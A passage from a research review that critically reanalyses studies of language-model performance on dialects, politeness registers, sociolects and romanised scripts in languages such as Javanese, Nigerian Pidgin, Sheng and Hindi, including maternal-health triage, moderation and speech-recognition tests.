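| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 83.1 → 81.3 | 72.9 → 68.1 | 72.6 → 70.1 | 64.7 → 54.2 |
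| Questions about a passage | 74.1 → 74.2 | 69.1 → 72.0 | 76.5 → 73.4 | 62.4 → 59.2 |
| The same questions without the passage | 16.5 → 15.5 | 9.5 → 8.8 | 23.3 → 22.7 | 7.2 → 7.3 |
| Questions about local culture | 77.3 → 78.4 | 66.5 → 61.0 | 72.4 → 70.8 | 48.6 → 46.1 |
| Translation into Indonesian | 85.5 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 77.3 | 80.4 → 77.8 | 60.4 → 54.1 |
| Average change | −0.4 | −1.9 | −2.6 | −4.8 |

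In Aji and Cohn's detailed results, most models scored lower in polite Javanese than in casual Javanese, and Qwen lost more than 10 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another. By 2025, the gap had practically closed for Gemini, the strongest model in the table. Its loss on causes and effects amounts to five questions out of 365, and it did slightly better in polite Javanese on three tasks, despite Aji and Cohn's statement that all models handle casual Javanese better on all tasks.

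The researchers attribute the pattern to how much of each register is online. Javanese speakers use Ngoko in everyday conversation and write Krama less often, and even the Javanese Wikipedia is mostly in the casual register. A quality filter modelled on that Wikipedia would probably favour casual text. The register with too little training text can therefore also be the polite one. A test in casual Javanese alone would overstate how well a model like Qwen understands a polite letter.

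Sundanese and Madurese don't follow the Javanese pattern. Most models translated polite Madurese better than casual Madurese. Gemini translated polite Sundanese better than casual Sundanese (88.2 against 78.6), but it answered more culture questions correctly in the casual register (81.4%) than in the polite one (78.8%). The paper labels the results for all three languages as Javanese, so these findings assume the order Javanese, Madurese, Sundanese, which fits its text best. Aji and Cohn suggest that people use polite Sundanese and Madurese more often than polite Javanese, including online.

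The translators' choices may also explain some of the differences. In one printed example about a battle, the polite Javanese version has *perang* where the casual one has *tarung*. The Sundanese versions reverse this, so the choice probably has little to do with politeness.

These tasks don't show whether a model can write Krama, which matters to someone who wants help with a message to a future father-in-law. A test of this would need a reliable way to score politeness. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, found that language models used as judges confused two neighbouring Korean politeness forms, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Adding a simple check of sentence endings raised agreement with human judges from 0.69 to 0.94. A similar check for Javanese would need a list of polite and casual words, because much of the difference is in vocabulary.

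### News style and everyday style in Nigerian Pidgin

Style in Nigerian Pidgin varies partly with education. The BBC has published news in pidgin since 2017, in a form meant for readers across West Africa. According to *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Shode and colleagues, 2024), the Nigerians who favour this form are mostly educated, while a wider public uses the everyday variety, Naija. "Two persons in the car were injured" is *Two pesin in di car dey injured* in BBC style and *Na wund di two pesin get for di moto* in Naija.

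The researchers took 500 sentences from the Naija Wikipedia and had a bilingual speaker translate them into English. A professional translator then turned the English into BBC-style pidgin. The table shows chrF++ scores for GPT-4o. Its last row shows how closely the pidgin sentences resemble the English ones before any translation.

| | BBC style | Naija |
|---|---|---|
| Pidgin to English | 83.6 | 68.9 |
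| English to pidgin | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| English to pidgin, with five examples in the prompt | 83.1 | 54.7 |
| Similarity of the pidgin to the English | 73.4 | 51.3 |

Adelani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards BBC style, but the 23-point gap between the two varieties mostly reflects how close BBC style is to English. A program that left the English sentences untranslated would score about 73 for BBC style and 51 for Naija (last row), and GPT-4o did hardly better in either variety when it had no examples. The test's BBC-style sentences were also translated from English, which makes them even closer to it.

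The effect of the five examples is better evidence of a bias. They raised the BBC-style score by 8.3 points and the Naija score by 3.0, which suggests that GPT-4o had already been trained on more BBC-style text. A collection used to train earlier models had about 160,000 BBC-style sentences and 25,000 in Naija. But Naija also scores lower because it has no standard spelling. For example, one reference translation has *bikos* ("because") where GPT-4o wrote *becos*.

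Wikipedia's Naija may not be typical of what people type either. Two volunteers told the researchers that they follow linguists' recommendations and prefer words from Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Many people's messages could be closer to English, and so easier for a model. GPT-4o is also old, and newer models may have learned more Naija.

Training on more varied text is one way to fix a model's errors on informal text, and cleaning up a message before it reaches the model is another. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), a study of English, found that the two methods fix different failures, so a developer first has to find out at which stage the model goes wrong.

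*Wazobia Eval* (Okoye, 2026) tests whether models can identify what a speaker feels from natural Nigerian Pidgin. The sentence *You don try well well* can praise the first graduate in a family or mock a mechanic who has damaged a customer's car. Models choose among 16 emotions, including "hustle fatigue" (exhaustion from a long economic struggle) and "forming" (pretending not to care).

In a pilot, GPT-5.5 got 7 of 16 items right. With so few items, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 23% to 67%. Okoye acknowledges this uncertainty in general terms. Without context, some phrases have several plausible readings, and nobody has yet measured how often two Nigerians would choose the same label. The pilot had no version in standard English, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from pidgin.

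### What researchers have tested on Sheng

Sheng is probably the best-known sociolect of a low-resource language in this research. *RideKE* (2025) traces it to young people in Nairobi's working-class neighbourhoods, who mixed Swahili, English and other Kenyan languages. Githiora, in *Sheng*, describes it as a non-standard form of Kenyan Swahili that has since spread to media, politics and advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 scores nearly as well on exam questions in Swahili as in English, but this is little evidence of how well it understands Sheng.

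For *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025), Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi collected 2,170 short answers from Kenyans about their health and their doctors. Some answers contain Sheng, and others contain regional words or English. The researchers asked nine models to use each text to predict its writer's questionnaire scores, such as the score for trust in doctors.

Each model was judged by how often it ranked a high scorer above a low scorer, where 0.5 is chance. The best results on the four questionnaires ranged from 0.59 to 0.71, compared with 0.72 to 0.85 for an older English model on a similar English dataset. On trust, a simple model that counts words and short phrases beat all the language models.

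The gap between the two languages is large, but Sheng may not be the cause, because the writers, texts and training data also differed. Oketch and colleagues also relate models' errors to features such as Sheng and loanwords. This analysis compares answers by different people, and those who use Sheng may also write less or about different things.

Studies of Kenyan WhatsApp messages show that a model can label a message correctly while misunderstanding it. In *Beyond Metrics* (2024), models had to label the sentiment of *Kama hauko shule shindaapo* and explain their answer. Three explanations with the label "neutral" translated the message differently: "If you are not at school, stay where you are", "If you hadn't gone to school, you would have passed" and "You are not going to school today". At most one translation can be right, but a benchmark that checked only the label would score all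 three answers the same.

Newer results are somewhat more encouraging. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2026) found that leading models interpreted such messages more consistently than smaller open models, whose interpretations became less stable when a message was ambiguous or the researchers reversed its sentiment.

No published study seems to have tested models on the same questions in Sheng and standard Swahili, so the size of any accuracy gap is unknown, as is whether current models have closed it. The same is true of most age-group, class and ethnic varieties of low-resource languages. The best controlled experiments on sociolects cover English and Dutch, which have far more training text. Those experiments can show how a model might go wrong, but their numbers shouldn't be used to estimate the gap for Sheng.

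### English exam questions in non-standard grammar

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program to rewrite test questions in the grammar of six English varieties. "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in African American Language. The program left the answers and any supporting text in standard English.

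The paper's headline figure, a fall in accuracy of up to about 20%, comes from an analysis restricted to questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. The table shows the results for African American Language with and without this restriction, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google) and MMLU (exam questions).

| Model | BoolQ, all reworded questions | BoolQ, only those correct before | MMLU, all reworded questions | MMLU, only those correct before |
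|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −3.6 | −14.1 | +0.1 | −15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.8 | −8.1 | −1.8 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.9 | −5.0 | −2.3 | −7.7 |

Keeping only the questions a model answered correctly in standard English makes a lower score on the reworded versions almost inevitable. A model that guesses on every question of a four-option test gets 25% right in any variety. If an evaluator keeps only the questions the model got right in standard English, its score there is 100% by definition. When it guesses again on the reworded versions, its score falls to 25%, even though the wording made no difference.

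Gemma similarly got 34.1% of MMLU questions right in both standard and Singaporean English, but the restricted analysis shows a loss of 21.6 points. Rewording turned about 850 of Gemma's correct answers into wrong ones. Since its overall score stayed the same, rewording must also have turned about as many wrong answers into correct ones, which the restricted analysis leaves out.

The results for all reworded questions are more reliable, though Pan and colleagues compare each variety with the same standard English score even when the program could reword only some of the questions. For Chicano English, it changed 6,772 of the 11,672 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini's score fell by 6.1 points. But the model lost only 4.8% of the answers it had got right before the rewording, which can't lower a score on the same questions by more than 4.8 points, so the reworded questions were probably harder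 to begin with. This matters much less for African American Language and Singaporean English, where the program changed nearly all the questions.

To isolate the effect of dialect grammar, the study would also need to test questions reworded in standard English. If a neutral paraphrase made a model lose 6% of its earlier correct answers and the dialect version made it lose 7.7%, only the 1.7-point difference would suggest trouble with the dialect. The control would also help with the three grammatical features the researchers single out, including *y'all*. They estimate that each accounts for at least 45% of the loss on questions where it applies, but they again count only questions the model had answered correctly before.

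*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to such a control. It uses about 1,200 reasoning problems in standard English and African American Language, and compares the dialect versions with standard text that contains typing errors or has been translated into other languages. Dialect wording lowered accuracy by 3.09 points on average across nine small open models, while the other changes lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Yang reports a gap in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5. A standard-English paraphrase would still be a better comparison than typing errors, because it would change the words without introducing errors.

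Yang also tested whether the tokeniser caused the accuracy gap, by having the models process every text character by character. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so splitting words into pieces doesn't explain it. The dialect text was also harder to predict for all nine base models (versions without training as chatbots). Their perplexity on it was about 1.75 times as high on average, which would be consistent with less dialect text in their training data.

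### How a reward model could favour standard wording

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with a reward model, a program that scores answers. It has typically learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result for two answers to the same question is:

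final odds = starting odds × exp(score difference / β)

Suppose a model is initially equally likely to answer in standard wording or in dialect, and the reward model scores the dialect answer 0.4 lower although it means the same thing. With β at 0.2, the odds in favour of standard wording become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the finished model would use it 88% of the time. A small but consistent difference in reward scores could therefore make dialect much rarer in the finished model's answers.

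Yang looked for such preferences in ten reward models. Each scored a correct answer twice, once after the problem in standard English and once after the same problem in African American Language. Eight of the ten showed a statistically significant difference, but not always in the same direction:

| Type of problem | Average score with standard wording minus score with dialect wording |
|---|---|
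| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The differences are also small compared with how much they vary from problem to problem. The largest effect size (Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation) was 0.25. At that size, if the differences followed a bell curve, about 60% of pairs would lean one way and 40% the other. Further training can reverse the preference. A reward model built on a base version of Llama 8B favoured standard wording by 0.41, while its counterpart built on the chatbot version favoured dialect by 0.19.

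This test is also weak evidence that a bias would reach the finished model, because the answer is the same whether or not the question is in dialect. If a reward model takes 0.4 points off every answer to a dialect question, the difference between two answers to that question stays the same, and so do the odds in the formula. The lower scores could still do harm if a developer used them to choose which conversations to train on, since fewer dialect conversations would be selected.

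Yang also had the reward models score single words and word pieces as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Those found only in dialect text, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored 0.55 higher on average than those found only in standard text, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. But these words also differ in meaning, so the higher scores may not be due to dialect. An earlier paper by Mire and colleagues, which Yang cites, reported a bias against African American Language in reward models. Yang trained no models, so the experiments can't show whether any of these preferences would appear in a finished chatbot.

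### Understanding speakers and judging them

A model can interpret a message correctly and still treat its writer unfairly. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities in the western Netherlands and takes many words from other languages, such as *doekoe* ("money") from Sranan, a language of Suriname. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, compared what people and language models associate with such words.

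The researchers recruited 90 native Dutch speakers and kept 83 after excluding those who had been distracted. The participants did a timed sorting task that measures how quickly people connect two ideas, and then rated the words directly. Language models did the same rating task and a word-association task modelled on the timed one. People strongly associated Straattaal with a migration background on both measures, and so did many of the models. Larger and newer models showed a stronger link in the word-association task.

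That association has some basis, because Straattaal emerged among people with roots in Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Dutch Antilles. A model that has learned the word *doekoe* has probably also learned who uses it. This does harm when it affects how the model treats someone. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues in which models linked German dialect speakers with traits such as being uneducated or careless, and these associations influenced simulated hiring decisions. The associations were stronger when the researchers named the dialect than when they only showed examples of it.

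A benchmark that only scores whether answers are correct can't detect this kind of bias, and improving a model's comprehension may not reduce it. An evaluator could test for it by giving a model the same job application in two varieties and comparing its decisions. The evaluator would also have to decide who counts as a speaker, which is harder for a sociolect than for a language. In the Straattaal study, 21 participants answered differently at the beginning and end when asked whether they used Straattaal.

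The closest evidence from a low-resource language comes from the Kenyan health study, in which SwahBERT, a model built for Swahili, tended to rate people from the Kamba ethnic group as more trusting of doctors than others. It ranked a trusting Kamba writer above a distrustful writer from another group about 30 percentage points more often than it ranked a trusting writer from another group above a distrustful Kamba writer. General-purpose models from the Llama and Qwen families showed much less of this bias. Oketch and colleagues suspect that SwahBERT had learned to rely on particular words or sentence patterns. The groups may also have written about different experiences with doctors. Only a test that put the same answer in both groups' wording could rule this out.

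## What happens when systems meet real users' messages

Most of the tests described so far use sentences that researchers wrote, translated or altered. Real users' messages are harder to study, because they are private and someone has to decide afterwards what the right response was. *Script Gap*, the most detailed study of such messages, uses WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers sent to a maternal-health organisation in India.

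### Sorting health messages by urgency

The organisation's medical staff answer questions about pregnancy and newborn babies. The researchers asked language models to label each of 3,153 messages as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. About 82% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones used Latin letters, often with improvised spelling. For example, *Baby ko goindice, Hogya* means that a baby has jaundice.

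The table shows F1 for two models, first on messages in native script and then on romanised ones. F1 here is an average over the three labels, weighted by how common each label is.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 → 79.9 | 82.0 → 77.8 |
| Kannada | 77.8 → 75.0 | 81.8 → 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 → 64.9 | 67.4 → 55.9 |
| Nepali | 80.7 → 71.8 | 80.1 → 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 → 78.3 | 85.0 → 73.5 |
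| Telugu | 81.5 → 73.1 | 77.6 → 66.6 |
| All messages | 78.5 → 75.9 | 78.2 → 70.5 |

Of the non-English messages in the sample, 62.6% were romanised. A test in native script alone would overstate Qwen3-80B's score for these users by about 0.626 × 7.7 = 4.8 points, and GPT-4o's by about 0.626 × 2.6 = 1.6 points. Both figures are approximate because F1 doesn't average exactly. The two models look equally good in native script, so a developer who tested only native script would have no reason to prefer GPT-4o.

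The bottom row probably understates the effect of script, because the two groups of messages contain different mixes of languages. Hindi, which both models handle well in either script, makes up about 40% of the romanised messages but only 14% of the native-script ones. Marathi, the models' weakest language in native script, makes up 24% of the native-script messages and 9% of the romanised ones. Comparing scripts within each language, and weighting each language's gap by its share of the romanised messages, gives an average gap of about 5 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Qwen3-80B. A native-script test with the same mix of languages as the full set of messages would then overstate the models' scores on that set by about 3 and 6 points, respectively.

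The overall romanised share of 62.6% is also uncertain. The researchers stratified their sample to cover all the languages and a range of message lengths, so the figure partly depends on how many messages they took in each language. The 82% for Hindi is a better guide to how often Hindi speakers on this service romanise their messages.

These are also different messages from different people, and those who type in Latin letters may ask about different things. The content of a message can affect how well models do. In an earlier version of the paper, five models averaged an F1 of 80.3 on romanised messages that contained some English and 70.4 on those that didn't. A few English words probably help a model work out the rest.

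### Missed emergencies and routine questions

A lower F1 can come from dangerous mistakes or fairly harmless ones. Emergency recall, the share of real emergencies that a model labels as emergencies, was 66.8% in native script and 65.4% in Latin letters. The size and direction of the difference varied by language. GPT-4o caught 80.0% of Punjabi emergencies in native script and 67.2% in Latin letters, but in Kannada it caught 50.0% in native script and 61.2% in Latin letters.

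If one message in ten is an emergency, a model with the overall recall rates would miss 346 of the 1,000 emergencies in 10,000 romanised messages, and 332 of the 1,000 in the same number of native-script messages. Closing the script gap would catch only 14 more emergencies, so most of the misses have little to do with script.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a health system built on a leading model and released in early 2026. The system identified only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other cases. Telling a model how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral changed the balance between these two errors. Prompt wording also mattered in *Script Gap*. On a sample of 500 messages, four prompts gave GPT-4o almost the same F1, from 75.6 to 76.7, but its emergency recall ranged from 48% to 61%, so a developer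 who chose a prompt by F1 alone could easily choose an unsafe one.

Most of the extra errors on romanised messages came from models labelling routine questions too vague. In the earlier version of the study, this happened to 13.5% of romanised non-emergencies and 7.0% of native-script ones. One user asked *Tika kb lgega isko* ("When will this one get the vaccine?"). Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the question correctly in its explanation, then labelled it too vague because it mentioned no symptoms. Such a mistake might make the user wait or answer a follow-up question, which is much less serious than a missed emergency.

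Some of these may not be mistakes. The labels used as the answer key in the earlier version came from a majority vote of three language models, which also saw the staff member's reply. The researchers compared the vote with labels that people with clinical backgrounds had given to 300 messages. The vote identified 86.8% of the messages these people had labelled as emergencies, but only 46.7% of those they had labelled as too vague. The answer key was therefore least reliable for the label that accounts for most of the gap.

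### Misunderstanding and misjudging

To test whether script itself lowers scores, the researchers also used questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, with each question in both native and romanised script. F1 still fell by 5.4 points on average, even though the content was the same. This is better evidence of a script effect than the WhatsApp messages, although prepared versions of English questions are less like what patients write.

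The researchers then had a language model judge from the tested model's explanations whether it had understood each question. Among the pairs judged to be understood in both versions, the average gap was 3.8 points. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain part of the loss. The rest comes from models that understand a message and still choose the wrong label, as happened with a pair about a patient who has a fever and stomach pain three days after colon surgery.

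The paper emphasises the second kind of error, but the results vary widely by language. Among pairs the model had understood, the gap was only 2.0 points in Hindi and 1.0 in Telugu, and in Punjabi the romanised version scored slightly higher. The gap was still 8.9 points in Marathi and 11.2 in Kannada. The model also understood just 145 pairs in Kannada, compared with 364 in Hindi, so comprehension is probably a bigger problem in Kannada too.

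The judge agreed with people in about 86% of the cases they both checked. It is less certain that a model's explanation shows how it reached its decision. Several prompts in the paper require the label before the explanation, so a model could choose a label based on a poor reading of the message and then give a better reading in its explanation.

The earlier version also argued that models are less certain when reading romanised text. GPT-OSS-20B's uncertainty about the next token averaged 5.6 bits in Latin letters and 3.6 bits in native script. But it averaged 4.9 bits in English, even though models did well on the English messages. Tokenisers also split the scripts differently, so uncertainty per token is a poor measure of how well a model understands each script.

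If a model reads symptoms correctly but misjudges their urgency, developers can use rules to judge urgency instead. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system in which the language model only extracts symptoms from live messages, and rules that clinicians can edit determine whether the case is an emergency. This makes decisions consistent and easy to check, but it doesn't help when the model misreads a symptom.

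Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for another Indian WhatsApp service, described in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*. It also uses rules to detect clear danger signs, while a second program looks for vaguer descriptions of the same problems. Urgent cases get a reply that experts wrote in advance. The rules depend on the stage of pregnancy, so a severe headache with blurred vision counts as a crisis during pregnancy but calls for same-day care after birth. The system caught 86.7% of emergencies in a 150-item test. That is higher than the recall in *Script Gap*, but the two tests used different items, so the higher figure doesn't show that the design works better.

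### Sending only uncertain messages to a second prompt

*Script Gap* tests a remedy called selective routing, which uses a second, script-aware prompt only for messages where the model seems unsure of its first answer. It compares this with using the script-aware prompt for every message. The table shows results on the romanised WhatsApp messages, averaged over the six languages, weighting each language equally.

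| Method | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, emergencies caught | Qwen3-80B, F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 73.8 | 62.5% | 66.9 | 63.9% |
| Script-aware prompt for every message | 76.7 | 50.8% | 76.5 | 65.3% |
| Script-aware prompt for uncertain messages | 81.4 | 68.7% | 74.6 | 73.2% |

Using the script-aware prompt for every message raised GPT-4o's F1 by about 3 points but lowered the share of emergencies it caught by about 12 points. Judged by F1 alone, this would have counted as an improvement. Selective routing raised both measures for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B. Using the script-aware prompt for every message would have given Qwen3-80B an F1 about 2 points higher than selective routing did, but the model would have missed more emergencies.

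Routing improved results in native script as well as romanised text. With routing in both scripts, the average gap between them shrank from 5.8 points to 1.2 for GPT-4o and from 12.1 to 6.9 for Qwen3-80B. The method sent 24% of GPT-4o's messages and 16% of Qwen3-80B's to the second prompt. Compared with using that prompt for every message, it cut generated text by about a quarter for GPT-4o and about half for Qwen3-80B.

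Even after routing, GPT-4o missed almost a third of romanised emergencies, which would be too many for a service where nobody checks the labels.

In the same service, converting romanised messages to native script recovered most of the lost performance, but the quality of the conversion matters. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) used fixed rules to turn romanised Bangla dialects back into Bangla script and recovered almost none of the loss. The paper concludes that romanisation destroys information. But the converted text had 14% to 21% of its characters wrong, and at most 14% of it matched the original exactly, so the models were given badly misspelled Bangla. *Script Gap* used GPT-4o for the conversion, and a language model can use context to infer which word the writer meant.

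### Newer models and romanised text

GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B are well behind the current models, and no published study seems to have repeated the triage test with their successors. The closest study tests writing rather than understanding. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) asked four newer models to put 142 English questions and answers into romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. The table shows how many of the 142 answers in each language were unusable, for instance because the model had copied the English or included native script.

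| Model | Hindi | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The two strongest models rarely failed outright. Gemini mostly slipped into native script, while Qwen often returned the English text unchanged.

An automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave Qwen's English copies a perfect 1.0 because they were identical to the original. Qwen's genuine romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. A developer who relied on this measure would reward the model for copying the English instead of doing the task.

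Native speakers also gave 72 of the answers a score out of 12. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73, Claude 9.30 and Qwen 4.48. Each language had only one rater, and the researchers had chosen many of the answers because something looked wrong with them, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude is uncertain. The results do suggest that romanised text is no longer a serious obstacle for the best models, at least when they write it. People's own spellings could still be harder to read, since a model writing romanised Hindi can use familiar ones.

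### Patients' questions at an eye hospital

*HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) tested 24 models on 749 questions from cataract patients and their families at a large hospital in urban India. They had sent the questions to a WhatsApp chatbot by text or voice between December 2023 and June 2024. Each model answered using extracts from the hospital's documents. GPT-4o then scored each answer's factual correctness from 0 to 2 by comparing it with one that doctors had approved.

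| Model | English (666 questions) | Hindi (19) | Kannada (23) | Telugu (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.62 | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4 | 1.56 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 1.43 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 1.42 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Most models did worse in the Indian languages, and Phi-3.5-MoE almost collapsed in Kannada. Gemma hardly changed, but it was also weak in English. The samples are tiny. With 14 Telugu questions, a single answer that drops from 2 to 0 lowers the average by 0.14. The patients also asked different things in each language. The paper's results for Tamil are identical to those for Kannada, evidently by mistake, so the table leaves Tamil out. (The figures fit 23 questions but not the 27 in Tamil, which suggests that they belong to Kannada.)

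English accounted for 89% of the questions, a very different language mix from that of the maternal-health service. Even within one country, the share of each language on one service can be a poor guide to its share on another.

The English questions weren't in standard English either. One patient asked how long to avoid "saving" after surgery, meaning shaving. One model replied that the patient "should not be saved for more than 15 days", and another gave advice about constipation. Gumma and colleagues found that such misspellings caused more trouble than mixed language. Most models correctly interpreted *kanna operation*, which uses the Tamil word for "eye", and questions that mixed Hindi and English, but rarer words were harder. When a patient asked how soon it was safe to take *karwat*, Hindi for turning over in bed, one model replied that cooking was fine after a week.

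The full range of questions was probably harder than this set, because Gumma and colleagues kept only questions for which doctors had approved GPT-4's original answer without changes. Questions that GPT-4 misread and a doctor then corrected were left out. This also gave GPT-4 an advantage over the other models. The set shows which kinds of wording confused models in 2024, but not how often patients got a bad answer.

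### Moderation in Arabic, Swahili and Bangla

Online platforms use automatic moderation to find abusive or dangerous posts. For the Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, there is more evidence that these systems have not been tested than that they fail. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not list Moroccan Arabic as supported by its moderation service or report testing the service on it, even though the company had reported gains in 40 languages. The paper comes from Typica.ai, which makes a competing model. A moderation service may also work in a dialect that its developer never tested, as chatbots often do.

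*Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study based on interviews with 22 AI experts, lists documented cases in which technology companies repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili and wrongly removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech. These failures affected real users, but the list doesn't show how often they happen or whether dialect or spelling caused them. Too few moderators or bad rules can also cause such failures.

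Newer work on Arabic shows that it also matters whether a system flags too much or too little. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several dialects, GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist. Smaller models trained for the task tended to miss sexism phrased as advice or praise. One system could therefore silence some users while another with a similar F1 score leaves others unprotected. The researchers recommend reporting results by dialect because pooled scores hid differences between dialects. Training on a particular dialect wasn't a reliable fix. Atlas-Chat, a model adapted to Moroccan Arabic, beat a related model on all three test sets, but its lead was largest on the Moroccan set in only two of four prompt conditions.

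The clearest measurements of how script affects moderation come from Bangla. *BanglaShield* (2026) asked six language models to rate how harmful a request was. The models rated 47.0% of unsafe requests in Bangla script as safe. Romanised text lowered F1 by an average of 7.8 points and halved the share of the most severe requests that the models rated correctly. As in the triage study, performance was already poor in the standard script, where the best model reached an F1 of only 43.9.

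Two other studies found the opposite. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), gpt-oss-120b understood 96% of romanised Bangla insults but only 79% of those in Bangla script, possibly because it had seen more of them in Latin letters. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found that models were more consistent on romanised Urdu than on Urdu in its usual script. The Urdu result comes from one dataset, and consistent answers can still be wrong. Still, romanised text isn't harder for every model and task.

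### Read and spontaneous speech

Many people speak to a phone instead of typing, so a system has to recognise their words first. Researchers measure mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. Many test recordings are of people reading prepared sentences aloud. Spontaneous speech has more hesitations, background noise and mixed language, so a test of read speech might be expected to overstate how well a system recognises it.

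Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, compared the two in 14 African languages.

| System | Word error rate, mostly read speech | Word error rate, spontaneous speech | Languages with more errors on spontaneous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara-v2 | 20.6% | 23.8% | 8 of 14 |
| Omnilingual CTC 7B | 27.2% | 32.2% | 8 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.8% | 32.1% | 3 of 14 |

Spontaneous speech was harder for two of the systems on average but easier for Gemini. The differences between languages were much larger. Omnilingual's error rate rose from 25.0% to 50.2% in Hausa but fell from 14.0% to 7.8% in Swahili. Awobade and colleagues suspect that some systems had trained on recordings similar to the spontaneous ones. The two sets of recordings also differ in speakers, topics and sound quality, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of spontaneity. The researchers work for Intron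 Health, which makes Sahara-v2. They used their best-performing model to pick out suspicious recordings for manual checking, which may have helped that model.

An average can also hide higher error rates on sentences containing the words that matter most, such as names and numbers. Sahara-v2's error rate was 16.1% on general speech, but 20.3% on sentences containing numbers and 23.1% on those containing names.

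*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) studied spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, using some of the same recordings as *AfriVox-v2*. Speakers described pictures in their own words. The best existing model that covered all 19 languages had an average word error rate of 52.3%. A smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned separately on each language lowered the average to 31.5%. They also tested read speech for six of the languages.

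| Language | Existing model, spontaneous | Existing model, read | Fine-tuned model, spontaneous | Fine-tuned model, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 34.1% | 15.9% | 25.0% | 22.3% |
| Fula | 52.7% | 43.6% | 38.7% | 51.8% |
| Lingala | 35.3% | 12.1% | 30.1% | 23.4% |
| Luganda | 31.9% | 41.6% | 11.2% | 51.3% |
| Oromo | 44.6% | 59.8% | 20.7% | 71.2% |
| Shona | 25.4% | 15.2% | 21.3% | 31.9% |
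| Average | 37.3% | 31.4% | 24.5% | 42.0% |

The existing model made fewer errors on read speech than on spontaneous speech in four of the six languages. In Lingala, it got about one word in eight wrong on read speech but more than one in three wrong on spontaneous speech, so the read-speech result alone would overstate how well it handles spontaneous speech. After fine-tuning on spontaneous speech, the average error rate was lower on spontaneous speech than on read speech. Speech recognition seems to work best on the kind of speech a model was trained on, and spontaneous speech is harder mainly when training included too little of it.

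Word error rates can exaggerate the practical problem. Olufemi and colleagues point out that the measure penalises hesitations and mixed language, which may not make a transcript harder to understand. But some failures are obvious, as when one small model transcribing Soga, a language of Uganda, started correctly and then repeated the word *emiti* more than 100 times. The researchers consider the error rates too high for the models to be used in healthcare without further checks.

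### Projected harm and measured harm

A wrong label or transcript in a test is an error. It becomes harm when someone gets worse care, loses a legitimate post or suffers in some other way because of it. *Script Gap* estimates that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at its partner organisation. The calculation multiplies the 41 million people the organisation has reached by the romanised share of the whole sample, including English, and by an average performance gap:

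41 million × 56% × 8.6% ≈ 1.97 million

This calculation assumes that each of the 41 million people sent one message. The organisation's programmes have reached that many caregivers and patients since 2014, but not all of them necessarily used the chat service. The 56% comes from the stratified sample, and the 8.6% is a difference in F1, not a percentage of messages. With GPT-4o's overall gap of 2.6 points, the same calculation gives about 600,000.

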